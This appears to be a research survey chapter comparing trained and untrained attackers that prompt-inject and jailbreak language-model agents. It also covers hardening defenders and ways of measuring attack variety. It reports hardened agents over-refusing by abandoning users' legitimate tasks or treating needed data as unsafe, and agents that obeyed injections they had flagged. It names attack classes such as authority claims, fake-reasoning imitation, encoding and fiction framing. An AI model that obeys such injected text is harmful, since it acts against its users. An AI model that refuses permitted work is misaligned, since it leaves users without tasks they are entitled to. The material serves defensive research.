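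| Goals | Scorer | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals | Language model with rubric | 33.9% | 85% |
| Unseen goals | garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The two rows use different scorers, so the drop from 85% to 29.4% is not a pure measure of lost skill. The gains over the untrained model are more informative. Training multiplied the success rate by about 2.5 on familiar goals and by about 1.4 on unseen ones. The gain on unseen goals can't come from exploiting the training judge, because that judge wasn't used to score them.

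Some of the shortfall came from how the researchers set up the test. For some unseen goals, the Qwen model that wrote the instructions changed the goal so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector did not test for. Trained and untrained attackers both scored zero on these goals. The detectors can also miss a real failure if it takes a form their programmers did not expect.

The results also showed some sign of overfitting to the training goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. The researchers chose their main attacker by its results on familiar goals. Another attacker, trained against a different defender, reached 37.8% success on the unseen goals. A developer training an attacker for new goals should therefore reserve some goals for deciding when to stop training and others for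 the final test.

Training on many goals may also make the reward harder to exploit. In early experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on a single goal with a garak detector as its judge. Its attacks were less complex and exploited the detector more often. The researchers found no significant exploitation in the full system, but it used a different judge as well as more goals, so either change could explain the improvement.

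### An attacker that learned to give orders

Training against a narrow set of defenders can limit an attacker even when the attacker can choose its words freely. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to talk an agent into misusing its tools. Slingshot sends messages to an agent that can, for example, read a customer's records, and it succeeds only if the agent makes the forbidden tool calls. Slingshot has no tools of its own and can't plant text in emails or files.

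Nellessen and Kachman adapted their scenarios from AgentDojo. They trained Slingshot on 70 tasks against one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using both an ordinary version and one instructed to watch for security threats. On 41 held-out tasks, Slingshot's success rate was 67.0%, up from 1.7% before training.

Two features of the test make this difference look larger. Nellessen and Kachman selected the 41 tasks because the untrained attacker almost always failed at them, so its low score partly reflects that selection. They also created many of their tasks by changing details of a smaller set, such as replacing a social security number with a passport number, so some held-out tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

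Slingshot learned to write short, blunt messages that read like commands to a computer system, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected elaborate persuasion. The messages stayed at around 70 tokens even when the limit was much higher. Slingshot wrote this way whether it could send one message or up to three, and its peak success rate during training was similar, at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three.

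Nellessen and Kachman then tried Slingshot on models it had not trained against. The table compares it with the untrained attacker under two sets of instructions, one that only stated the goal and one that also suggested how to attack.

| Defender | Untrained, goal only | Untrained, with attack advice | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
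| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot's blunt commands worked on several other models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash often complied with the untrained attacker too. Training made the attacker worse against the last three models. The untrained attacker with advice broke Claude 3 Haiku in about 49 of 4,100 attempts, while Slingshot never broke it.

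Nellessen and Kachman conclude that an attacker doesn't need complex persuasion to break some agents. That fits the models in the upper part of the table. The study can't establish whether persuasion would work on the others, because training put little pressure on Slingshot to learn it. Commands worked on the only model it trained against, conversations lasted at most three turns, and a 7-billion-parameter attacker may not be very persuasive. Adding a defender that resists commands would have put more pressure on Slingshot to learn other strategies.

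### When training is worth the trouble

A developer could skip attacker training and test a model by giving a capable general model access to it. How well this works depends partly on the attacker's size. Small models like Slingshot's can go from failing almost every time to succeeding often after training. GPT-5.5 was already a competent attacker before training, which helped it most on difficult tasks. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison on AgentDojo, a trained attacker also did better when the budget was large.

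Training an attacker also has to save at least as much compute as it uses. Nellessen and Kachman found that 156 GPU-hours of training cut the average number of attempts before the first success from 52.3 to 1.3 on the tasks each attacker solved. If each attempt took one GPU-minute, the trained attacker would save 51 GPU-minutes per task and make up for its training after about 184 tasks. This estimate is rough because the trained attacker also solved tasks that the untrained one could not.

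GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI can justify this because it uses the attacker repeatedly to test new models and generate training data for them. For a company checking one product once, an untrained agent is probably the better choice. The company can also switch the agent to a better general model without retraining it.

Anthropic's Anvil is a recent example of how far an agent built on a general model can go. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe it as a system that uses Claude to search autonomously for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives results from three areas:

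- In biosecurity, Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied with them in the other.
- In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
- In information security, it found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

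In one bug bounty for a biosecurity classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), which appears to describe the same biosecurity result, reports that the automated system needed less than 48 hours.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 435 requests and 102,200, although the comparison uses only one first success for each side. If people and Anvil had the same chance of success on every request, a gap this large in Anvil's favour would occur in only about one in 236 comparisons.

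Anvil's results are less helpful for deciding whether to train an attacker, because 智东西 compares Anvil with people and doesn't say whether Anthropic trained Claude specifically for attacking. If Anthropic didn't, Anvil would be strong evidence that a good model with enough access to the defender can outperform experts without being trained to attack. Even then, a trained version might find more, as GPT-Red found more than GPT-5.5.

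### What people can still add

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red's higher score does not make it better than human red-teamers in every respect, since humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not try. The competition could not test this ability because it fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so GPT-Red and the human participants could vary only the text of their attacks.

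GPT-Red can discover new techniques within such a slot. It found attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, which were new to OpenAI at the time, although another research group discovered the same technique independently. Finding a new slot is a different task. A person can ask whether an agent trusts two emails more than one, or whether it obeys an instruction file from a stranger's repository. GPT-Red's rules cover neither question, so more training under the same rules would not answer them.

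AI companies still pay people to attack their systems. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan announced a red-teaming challenge with leading AI labs and a prize pool of $300,000, which it describes in its *Latest News* as the largest ever offered. If people find a new route of attack, a developer can build a training environment around it and have a trained attacker explore it at a scale that people could not match.

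## Whether hardened models resist attacks they have not seen

Developers collect attacks largely to train their models to resist them. This hardening gives little protection if a model resists only the attacks in its training data, because a real adversary will probably use different ones.

Unseen attacks vary in how far they are from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model that guards a PIN to refuse anyone posing as an administrator. A fake administrator with a new story is an unseen attack, but an easy one to resist. The same trick in an email may be harder. A request to translate the developer's message is harder still, because training against fake administrators doesn't help with it. The hardest opponent is someone who studies the finished model and keeps trying attacks until one works.

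Many published tests are relatively easy. *TRACER* (2026), a method for training models against indirect injection, used new maths problems and reworded attacks in its tests but kept the same families of attack. It therefore claims robustness only to known or closely related attacks. *SecAlign* trained a model on two simple kinds of attack and reported that the model also resisted stronger, unseen ones. Nasr and colleagues later showed that adaptive attacks could break its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

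### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 with attacks from GPT-Red, then tested it on attacks that differed to varying degrees from those used in training. The largest improvement was on fake-reasoning attacks, in which the injected text imitates the defending model's reasoning. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

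GPT-5.6 had very likely trained on examples of the technique used in this test, because an early version of GPT-Red discovered it. The result shows that a developer can almost eliminate a known weakness, but not how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, since GPT-5.6 is also a newer and more capable model than GPT-5.1.

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The 4.1% failure rate on fake-reasoning attacks is about 80 times as high. A low average failure rate over many attacks can therefore hide a kind of attack that works far more often.

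For indirect injection, OpenAI built three harder tests:

- **Stronger attacks.** OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **New scenarios.** In each broad area, such as web search, OpenAI kept one dataset of tasks out of training.
- **A new domain.** OpenAI kept all agentic coding tasks out of the robustness training.

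GPT-5.6's resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues warn that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so some recorded failures are not real. Even so, the results are well below the 95.9% for fake reasoning. Some of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar work, but it protects the model much less there.

OpenAI's published examples give some idea of what GPT-5.6 learned. In one, a web page contained an instruction to put a stranger's bank account into a document about a children's football camp. GPT-5.1 copied the account into the document, whereas GPT-5.6 identified the instruction as malicious and ignored it. In another, a fake error message contained an instruction to change a software project so that it would download and run an outside script. GPT-5.5 made the change, while GPT-5.6 ran the project's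 checks without making it.

### Attacks written by people

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 public competition, after inspection removed one grading error. These attacks are a useful check on whether the model learned to resist only the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

However, people wrote the replayed attacks to beat older models, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that every one of those models was compromised at least once. In a replay, participants can't revise an attack after seeing the response. The perfect score shows that these particular attacks fail against GPT-5.6, but people who could experiment on the model might well write others that succeed.

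### A fresh attack on the finished model

OpenAI did run one adaptive test, in which GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and write new attacks. The test used a copy of the competition with scenarios that were new to the defender. On average, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each release since GPT-5.3. The test left out the additional safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, so a real adversary would face more obstacles.

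The 4% is a share of attempts, so it is not comparable with GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. GPT-Red may have broken GPT-5.6 in well over 4% of scenarios.

A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.6 had been trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red used much the same skills when it attacked the model again. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might learn different ones.

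Outside researchers have run a similar test. After training in stages, the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in most scenarios against GPT-5.6-Luna and nearly half against GPT-5.6-Terra. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI may have hardened Luna and Terra less than Sol, and the researchers used different tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did better against attackers from outside the company. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against it on AgentDojo, and none succeeded in more than six of the 97 scenarios (6.2%). Their own system, AUTOPI, succeeded in six and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* in five. A fixed attack succeeded in four, so adapting to the model added little. But the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* had trained on OpenAI's models, and one trained in stages against Haiku 5.5 might succeed more often.

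Whether a model resists also depends on the attacker's ability and method. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models against attackers of increasing general capability, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and concluded that prompt injection remains unsolved. Attackers did better when they could see the defender's reasoning. A ready-made database of strategies helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one. In one comparison, an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the study's own attacker broke 6 with just 25 queries.

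### Co-trained defenders on unfamiliar jailbreaks

Resistance to jailbreaks also varies with how different they are from the training attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared two AdvGRPO defenders, co-trained against attackers of different sizes, with defenders from Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. All the defenders were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of the table give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

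| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
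| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Training against the 14B attacker cut the attack success rate by 93% on WildGuardTest and by 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but by only 39% on DAN, whose prompts came from people online. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on WildJailbreak but by only 1.7 on DAN. A stronger attacker evidently doesn't help much against kinds of attack that it never generates during training.

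Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attackers' narrow range of framings may explain the weak result on DAN. They haven't trained a defender against more varied attacks to test this. Co-training can protect better against these prompts, as AdvGame's 10.3% shows, but AdvGame differs from AdvGRPO in many other ways.

The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper, so differences in testing could account for some of the gaps. Even the original model's HarmBench score varies, from 18.8% in this comparison to 31.6% in the AdvGame experiment that removed parts of the system one at a time.

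### More attacks but a weaker defence

If narrow attack data leave gaps, a developer can't judge a training set by its size. A November 2026 study by KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, Zhejiang University in China and the University of Waterloo in Canada compared two such sets. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the study.

The researchers ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each attacker's successful injections, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last row gives the success rate of whichever unseen attack did best against each copy:

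| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith found more attacks and broke about twice as many tasks, yet the defender trained on its attacks was the weaker one. The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups.

The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to the attackers reusing tricks that work, such as saying that the user's task is already complete. By their own measure, the coverage of both collections grew little after the early part of training.

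Repetition explains why thousands of extra attacks might add nothing, but it is less clear why they would make the defender worse. The most common tricks may dominate training, so that the model learns to recognise them instead of checking what the user asked for. The comparison can't test this directly because the collections differ in origin as well as size. Training on a random sample of 4,282 PISmith attacks would separate the effects of size and origin.

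The sample is also small. The worst results correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, a gap of just under two standard errors if the results are independent. If the two collections were equally good and each setup were a coin toss, RL-Hammer's would do better in at least three of the four setups about 31% of the time. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages overstate how often an ordinary task would be hijacked. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't always give a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually gives a worse one.

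The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it has not found before. It then trains the defender to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request.

Standard injection attacks succeeded against PIPETTE's defenders less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries broke up to four of the 40 chosen tasks (10%) on the three models tested this way. That is well below 47.5% or 27.5%, but PIPETTE changes both the attacks and what the defender learns to do with them, so the improvement can't all be credited to the technique reward.

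### When training makes one kind of attack more effective

Hardening did clearer harm in an earlier study from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attack templates and attacks from RL-Hammer, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered on two templates, and He and colleagues conclude that the model had learned brittle rules for spotting them.

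Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as evidence that narrow attacks weaken a defender. The rest of what appears to be the same experiment is more favourable to training:

| Training | Unseen fixed attacks, average success | Adaptive search, success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed and RL-Hammer attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

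Training reduced the average success of unseen attacks, although it made one family more effective. The average may overstate the model's resistance to new attacks, because two of the five families counted as unseen were the templates that RL-Hammer had converged on. The model may have resisted those two partly because it had trained on close imitations of them.

The increase is also uncertain. Five percentage points amount to 21 extra successes over the study's 420 test cases, and the result comes from one training run. The 25.7% seems to describe the model before any of this training, since the other starting figures match the untrained model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the RL-Hammer attacks from the effect of the fixed templates.

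The last row of the table gives stronger evidence of resistance to unseen attacks. Training the model to reason about whether an action follows from the user's task cut the average success rate of these attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. What a model is trained to check may matter as much as the variety of attacks used in training.

He and colleagues also tested a reward for varied strategies. A language model summarised how each attack worked, and the attacker received a higher reward if a dictionary of known strategies explained the summary poorly. They divided the attacker's training into five phases and used each phase's attacks to train a fresh defender. Without the reward, an unseen kind of attack succeeded 20% of the time against the first defender and 25% against the last. With the reward, its success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour the reward, but the final defenders differ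 by only five percentage points because the first defender in the run with the reward was much worse.

### An instruction in an unfamiliar place

Training can also be narrow in where the attacks appear. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that users pasted into the conversation.

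A plausible explanation is that the model learned to distrust tool results and trust the user's message. If someone pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks for a summary, any instructions in the email arrive inside the trusted message. Tests that covered only attacks in tool results would have shown an improvement and missed this problem. Anthropic reported the problem in early versions, so the example doesn't show that the released model has it.

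### What hardening does to ordinary work

A model can resist more attacks by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In the comparison of jailbreak defenders, the amount of over-refusal depended on the test, so a developer who ran only one test could miss the problem. Self-RedTeam answered nearly as many of WildJailbreak's harmless requests as the original model, but the share it answered on XSTest fell from 95.6% to 82.8%. The AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker showed the opposite pattern, dropping about ten percentage points on WildJailbreak and two on XSTest.

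Self-RedTeam also lost some general ability. Its score on ARC-C, a test of scientific reasoning, fell from 89.9% to 80.0%, while the AdvGame and AdvGRPO defenders stayed at about 90%.

Agents trained to resist attacks can over-refuse by abandoning the user's task. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on attacks alone cut the share of tasks completed with no attack present from 61.9% to 49.5%. Their full method, RETA, raised the share back to 60.8% by rewarding the defender separately for rejecting the injection and for finishing the user's task. In some of the remaining failures they read, the agent treated all outside data as unsafe, even data the task required. An agent paying a bill, for example, can't ignore the amount on it. In other failures, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

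A model with a low attack success rate may also complete fewer of its users' tasks. Under adaptive attack on 40 vulnerable tasks, RETA let through 2.9% of injections on average, compared with 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign, but it completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 69.2%. For every 100 attacked tasks, RETA would therefore prevent about ten more hijackings and leave about 13 more tasks unfinished. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that handles payments, but perhaps not for one that only sorts newsletters.

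PIPETTE does not appear to cause over-refusal on ordinary tasks. Zorz reports that the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 61.86% for the original. The difference is small enough to be noise.

Damianakis and Psounis replayed AUTOPI's successful injections against three systems that place defences around a model, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. The systems also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. The replayed attacks were not adapted to the new defences, so a determined adversary would probably succeed more often.

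OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that the gains in robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It tested this with general benchmarks and tasks designed to reveal over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for the over-refusal tasks, so OpenAI's results can't be compared with the trade-offs measured for RETA or the jailbreak defenders.

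## How coverage is measured

A model trained to resist a narrow set of attacks can remain vulnerable to other kinds, so a developer needs to know which kinds the attacker has tried. A success rate doesn't show this. Suppose one attacker breaks the defender in 80 of 100 scenarios using 2 of the 34 techniques on a list, and another breaks it in 60 using 20. The first attacker gives a better idea of how easily the defender breaks, but the second has found ten times as many techniques that work. Training the defender to resist the first attacker's two techniques might stop that attacker completely, but might leave it vulnerable to at least 18 of the second attacker's techniques.

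### Why an untested technique flatters the defender

A real adversary needs only one technique that works, so what matters is how the defender copes with the technique it handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the defender survives the best possible attacker that uses only attacks of kind c. If C is the set of all kinds of attack and S is the set that a test includes, then

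min over S of R(c) ≥ min over C of R(c)

Adding a kind of attack to the test can lower the defender's minimum survival rate but can't raise it. For example, suppose a defender survives impersonation in 95% of scenarios, translation in 90% and encoded text in 40%. A test that leaves out encoded text would give a minimum of 90% when the true figure is 40%.

A test can allow an attack technique without properly measuring a model's resistance to it. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios but withstood an attacker restricted to turn injection in only 36%. The general attacker could also use turn injection, so the best possible general attacker would have succeeded at least as often as the restricted one.

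Even the true minimum can overstate robustness. If two techniques each break 40 of 100 scenarios with no overlap, the minimum is 60%, but an adversary who tries both breaks 80.

### A list of 34 techniques

To compare attackers by technique coverage, researchers need a shared list whose entries don't overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort the techniques in PIATLAS, the list that AUTOPI uses, by how the attacker builds the text. Each of the six classes changes a different part of the injection:

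| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Adding emphasis to a command | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source | Imitating the format of a trusted message | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a filter can read it | Encoding it or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Framing the request as fiction or role play | 4 | 13 |
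| The form of the response | Telling the model not to refuse | 3 | 18 |

The published list has 131 sub-techniques. The table shows the version that AUTOPI uses, which adds one for strings without meaning.

Damianakis and Psounis applied the taxonomy to public attack data and found that common agent benchmarks use only two to four of its six classes. People attacking a live defence in a competition relied much more on false sources, obfuscation and social pressure. A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being tested against the methods that people prefer.

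Technique coverage ignores how often each technique works. An attacker with 97 successes from fiction and one each from three other techniques covers four techniques, as does an attacker with 25 successes from each. A measure of evenness can separate them. Normalised entropy is

−Σ p ln p / ln K

where p is each technique's share of the successes and K is the number of techniques. It is about 0.12 for the first attacker and 1 for the second.

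Another measure, the Jaccard distance, compares the sets of techniques used in two successful attacks. It is the fraction of all the techniques in the pair that appear in only one of the attacks. If one attack combines an authority claim with urgency and another combines an authority claim with fiction, two of the three techniques appear in only one attack, so the distance is about 0.67. A low average over all pairs means the attacker keeps using much the same combination.

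### Measuring variety without a list

The average embedding distance between attacks, which Attack Diversity Retention tracks during training, needs no list of techniques. But it depends on how many copies of each attack a collection contains. Two unrelated texts have a distance of 1, but with four copies of each the average falls to 0.57. The Vendi score avoids this by estimating the effective number of distinct attacks:

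VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

To calculate the Vendi score, researchers put the similarity of every pair of attacks into a k-by-k table and divide each entry by k. The λ values are the eigenvalues of the resulting table. They add up to 1 and show how the attacks are spread over independent directions. A collection with equal numbers of copies of two unrelated texts has a score of 2, however many copies it contains. Two attacks with a similarity of 0.5 have a score of about 1.75.

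Counting groups of similar attacks requires a similarity threshold, which Kwon and colleagues set at 0.7 when they counted Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups. A higher threshold splits the groups and raises the count. When they raised it, the counts for the GFlowNets kept growing while those for most other methods soon levelled off, so the size of Stable-GFlowNet's lead depends on the threshold.

All three measures depend on which texts the embedding model places close together. Most embedding models mainly represent a text's subject, so two requests framed as fiction but about different subjects can be further apart than a fiction request and a translation request about the same subject. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis replace the attacker's goal and any names with placeholders. They also use an embedding model instructed to represent how the text persuades instead of its subject.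 In the PIATLAS study, agreement between the taxonomy and automatic groupings from that model was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

### Counting consequences and places

An attacker could cover all 34 PIATLAS techniques with emails that all ask for the same password, because the taxonomy doesn't classify attacks by goal or place of insertion. For its system that red-teams agents, *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead counts one vulnerability for each combination of consequence, injection method and place of insertion that succeeds at least once. If an injection in a calendar entry makes an agent send an unauthorised email, a reworded version adds nothing to the count, but using the same method successfully in a document adds one.

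ASPIRE maps how untrusted text might travel from a mailbox or calendar through the agent to a harmful action. One component, Explore, looks for untested combinations. Another, Exploit, repeats and extends promising ones. He and colleagues ran each alone and then both together against Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
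| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit alone had a higher success rate than Explore alone, while Explore did better on vulnerabilities. Using both gave the best result on each measure, but part of that gain may come from running more tests, since each component proposes up to eight per round.

The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. The first two columns of figures below are success rates on two benchmarks, and the last is the number of distinct vulnerabilities across both:

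| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities. Because the search involves chance, repeating it could reverse the order of counts as close as 78 and 84. A firmer result is that none of the three defences eliminated any of ASPIRE's six successful injection methods.

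These success rates aren't comparable with others on AgentDojo. ASPIRE uses the benchmark's tools but chooses its own consequences and writes both the harmless user request and the injection, so it can search for combinations that are likely to work.

ASPIRE's count of 96 vulnerabilities also has no fixed total to compare against, because the system generates new consequences as it searches. The 96 include 43 consequences but only six methods, which makes ASPIRE better at showing what an attack could do than how many kinds of text could cause it.

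### AUTOPI against trained attackers

AUTOPI, from November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to compare attackers by technique coverage. Its full search tries an existing injection, called the seed, then tries one injection per sub-technique, and then revises each failed injection up to three times. Users can also stop after trying each sub-technique once, or only revise the seed.

Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three other adaptive attackers:

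- The attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which learns by reinforcement learning in stages.
- PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies from practice runs before the test.
- AutoDojo, which has a language model improve injections during the test, without prior training.

The main target was Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. To compare success rates at equal compute, Damianakis and Psounis set the budget at about 51 GPU-hours, including any training, which was the amount AUTOPI's full search had used. This allowed 529 attempts per scenario by AUTOPI, 41 by the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* and 32 by PIMiner. AutoDojo used about three times its share and could not run on the workspace tasks, the hardest of AgentDojo's four groups.

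| Attacker | Success, all tasks | Success, without workspace | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 48 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | – | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |
| AUTOPI, one pass through the list | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 | 54 |
| AUTOPI, full search | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 78 |
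| AUTOPI, revising the seed | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 35 |

The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which the other attackers had more attempts than the equal-cost budget allowed. AUTOPI's full search still covered the most techniques, although the extra attempts should have helped the others. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios but relied heavily on a few methods. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply.

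AUTOPI's full search found six working techniques that the other three attackers missed, including encoding, language switching and fiction. The others found three that it missed: splitting up the text, rewording it and appealing to emotion. Together, the four attackers made all 34 techniques work at least once. Qwen3.6-35B was vulnerable to all 12 techniques missing from PIMiner's results, so their absence reflects PIMiner's limits.

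Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break. This table covers a sample of 97 scenarios, or 57 for AutoDojo:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| AutoDojo | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AUTOPI, full search | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| AUTOPI, revising the seed | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Damianakis and Psounis describe this as 25% to 400% higher class coverage than the other adaptive attackers, but the percentages make a small difference look large. Four of the full search's six successes were on scenarios the seed had already broken, so the search's lead of two classes and four techniques over the seed comes from only two injections. One more success by another attacker could change the attackers' ranking.

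### Testing the measure

AUTOPI writes its attacks from the same list of sub-techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them, which could inflate its coverage. An attacker with no exposure to the list might vary its attacks in ways the list doesn't include. To limit any inflation, the labelling process uses only an attack's text, not the intended sub-technique. In a check of 132 successful attacks from the pass through the list, 73% were labelled with the intended sub-technique.

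Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers using embeddings, which don't depend on the list. Since attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a technique, they counted the techniques in random samples of 98 successes from each:

| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes | Distance between technique sets | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
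| *Climbing the Hill* | 16.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| AUTOPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AUTOPI, revising the seed | 14.9 | – | 0.41 | 8.0 |

AUTOPI's full search and PIMiner are about equally varied by the embedding measures, though PIMiner scored higher with a second embedding model. The full search led with both models on the scenarios that the seed could not break, where AUTOPI had to write its own attacks. The evidence that AUTOPI is more varied than PIMiner is therefore weaker than their technique counts, 31 and 22, suggest, but AUTOPI's lead over the other two attackers looks more secure.

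The table also shows that embedding measures are a poor substitute for technique coverage. Revising the seed used the fewest techniques but scored well on embedding distance, while AutoDojo used more techniques and scored worst on it.

AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner also depends on sample size. In samples of 98 successes, AUTOPI covered 2.5 more techniques than PIMiner, but across all of its roughly 400 successes, it covered nine more. Much of its lead therefore comes from techniques that rarely succeeded.

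Labelling errors also distort coverage most for rare techniques, because one wrong label is enough to count a technique as covered. Only one of the 788 labelled successes from the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* was labelled as using fiction, role play or another change of situation. If the labelling process wrongly applied that label to one attack in 1,000, the chance of at least one false label among 788 attacks would be about 55%, so the attacker's sixth class could easily be a mistake.

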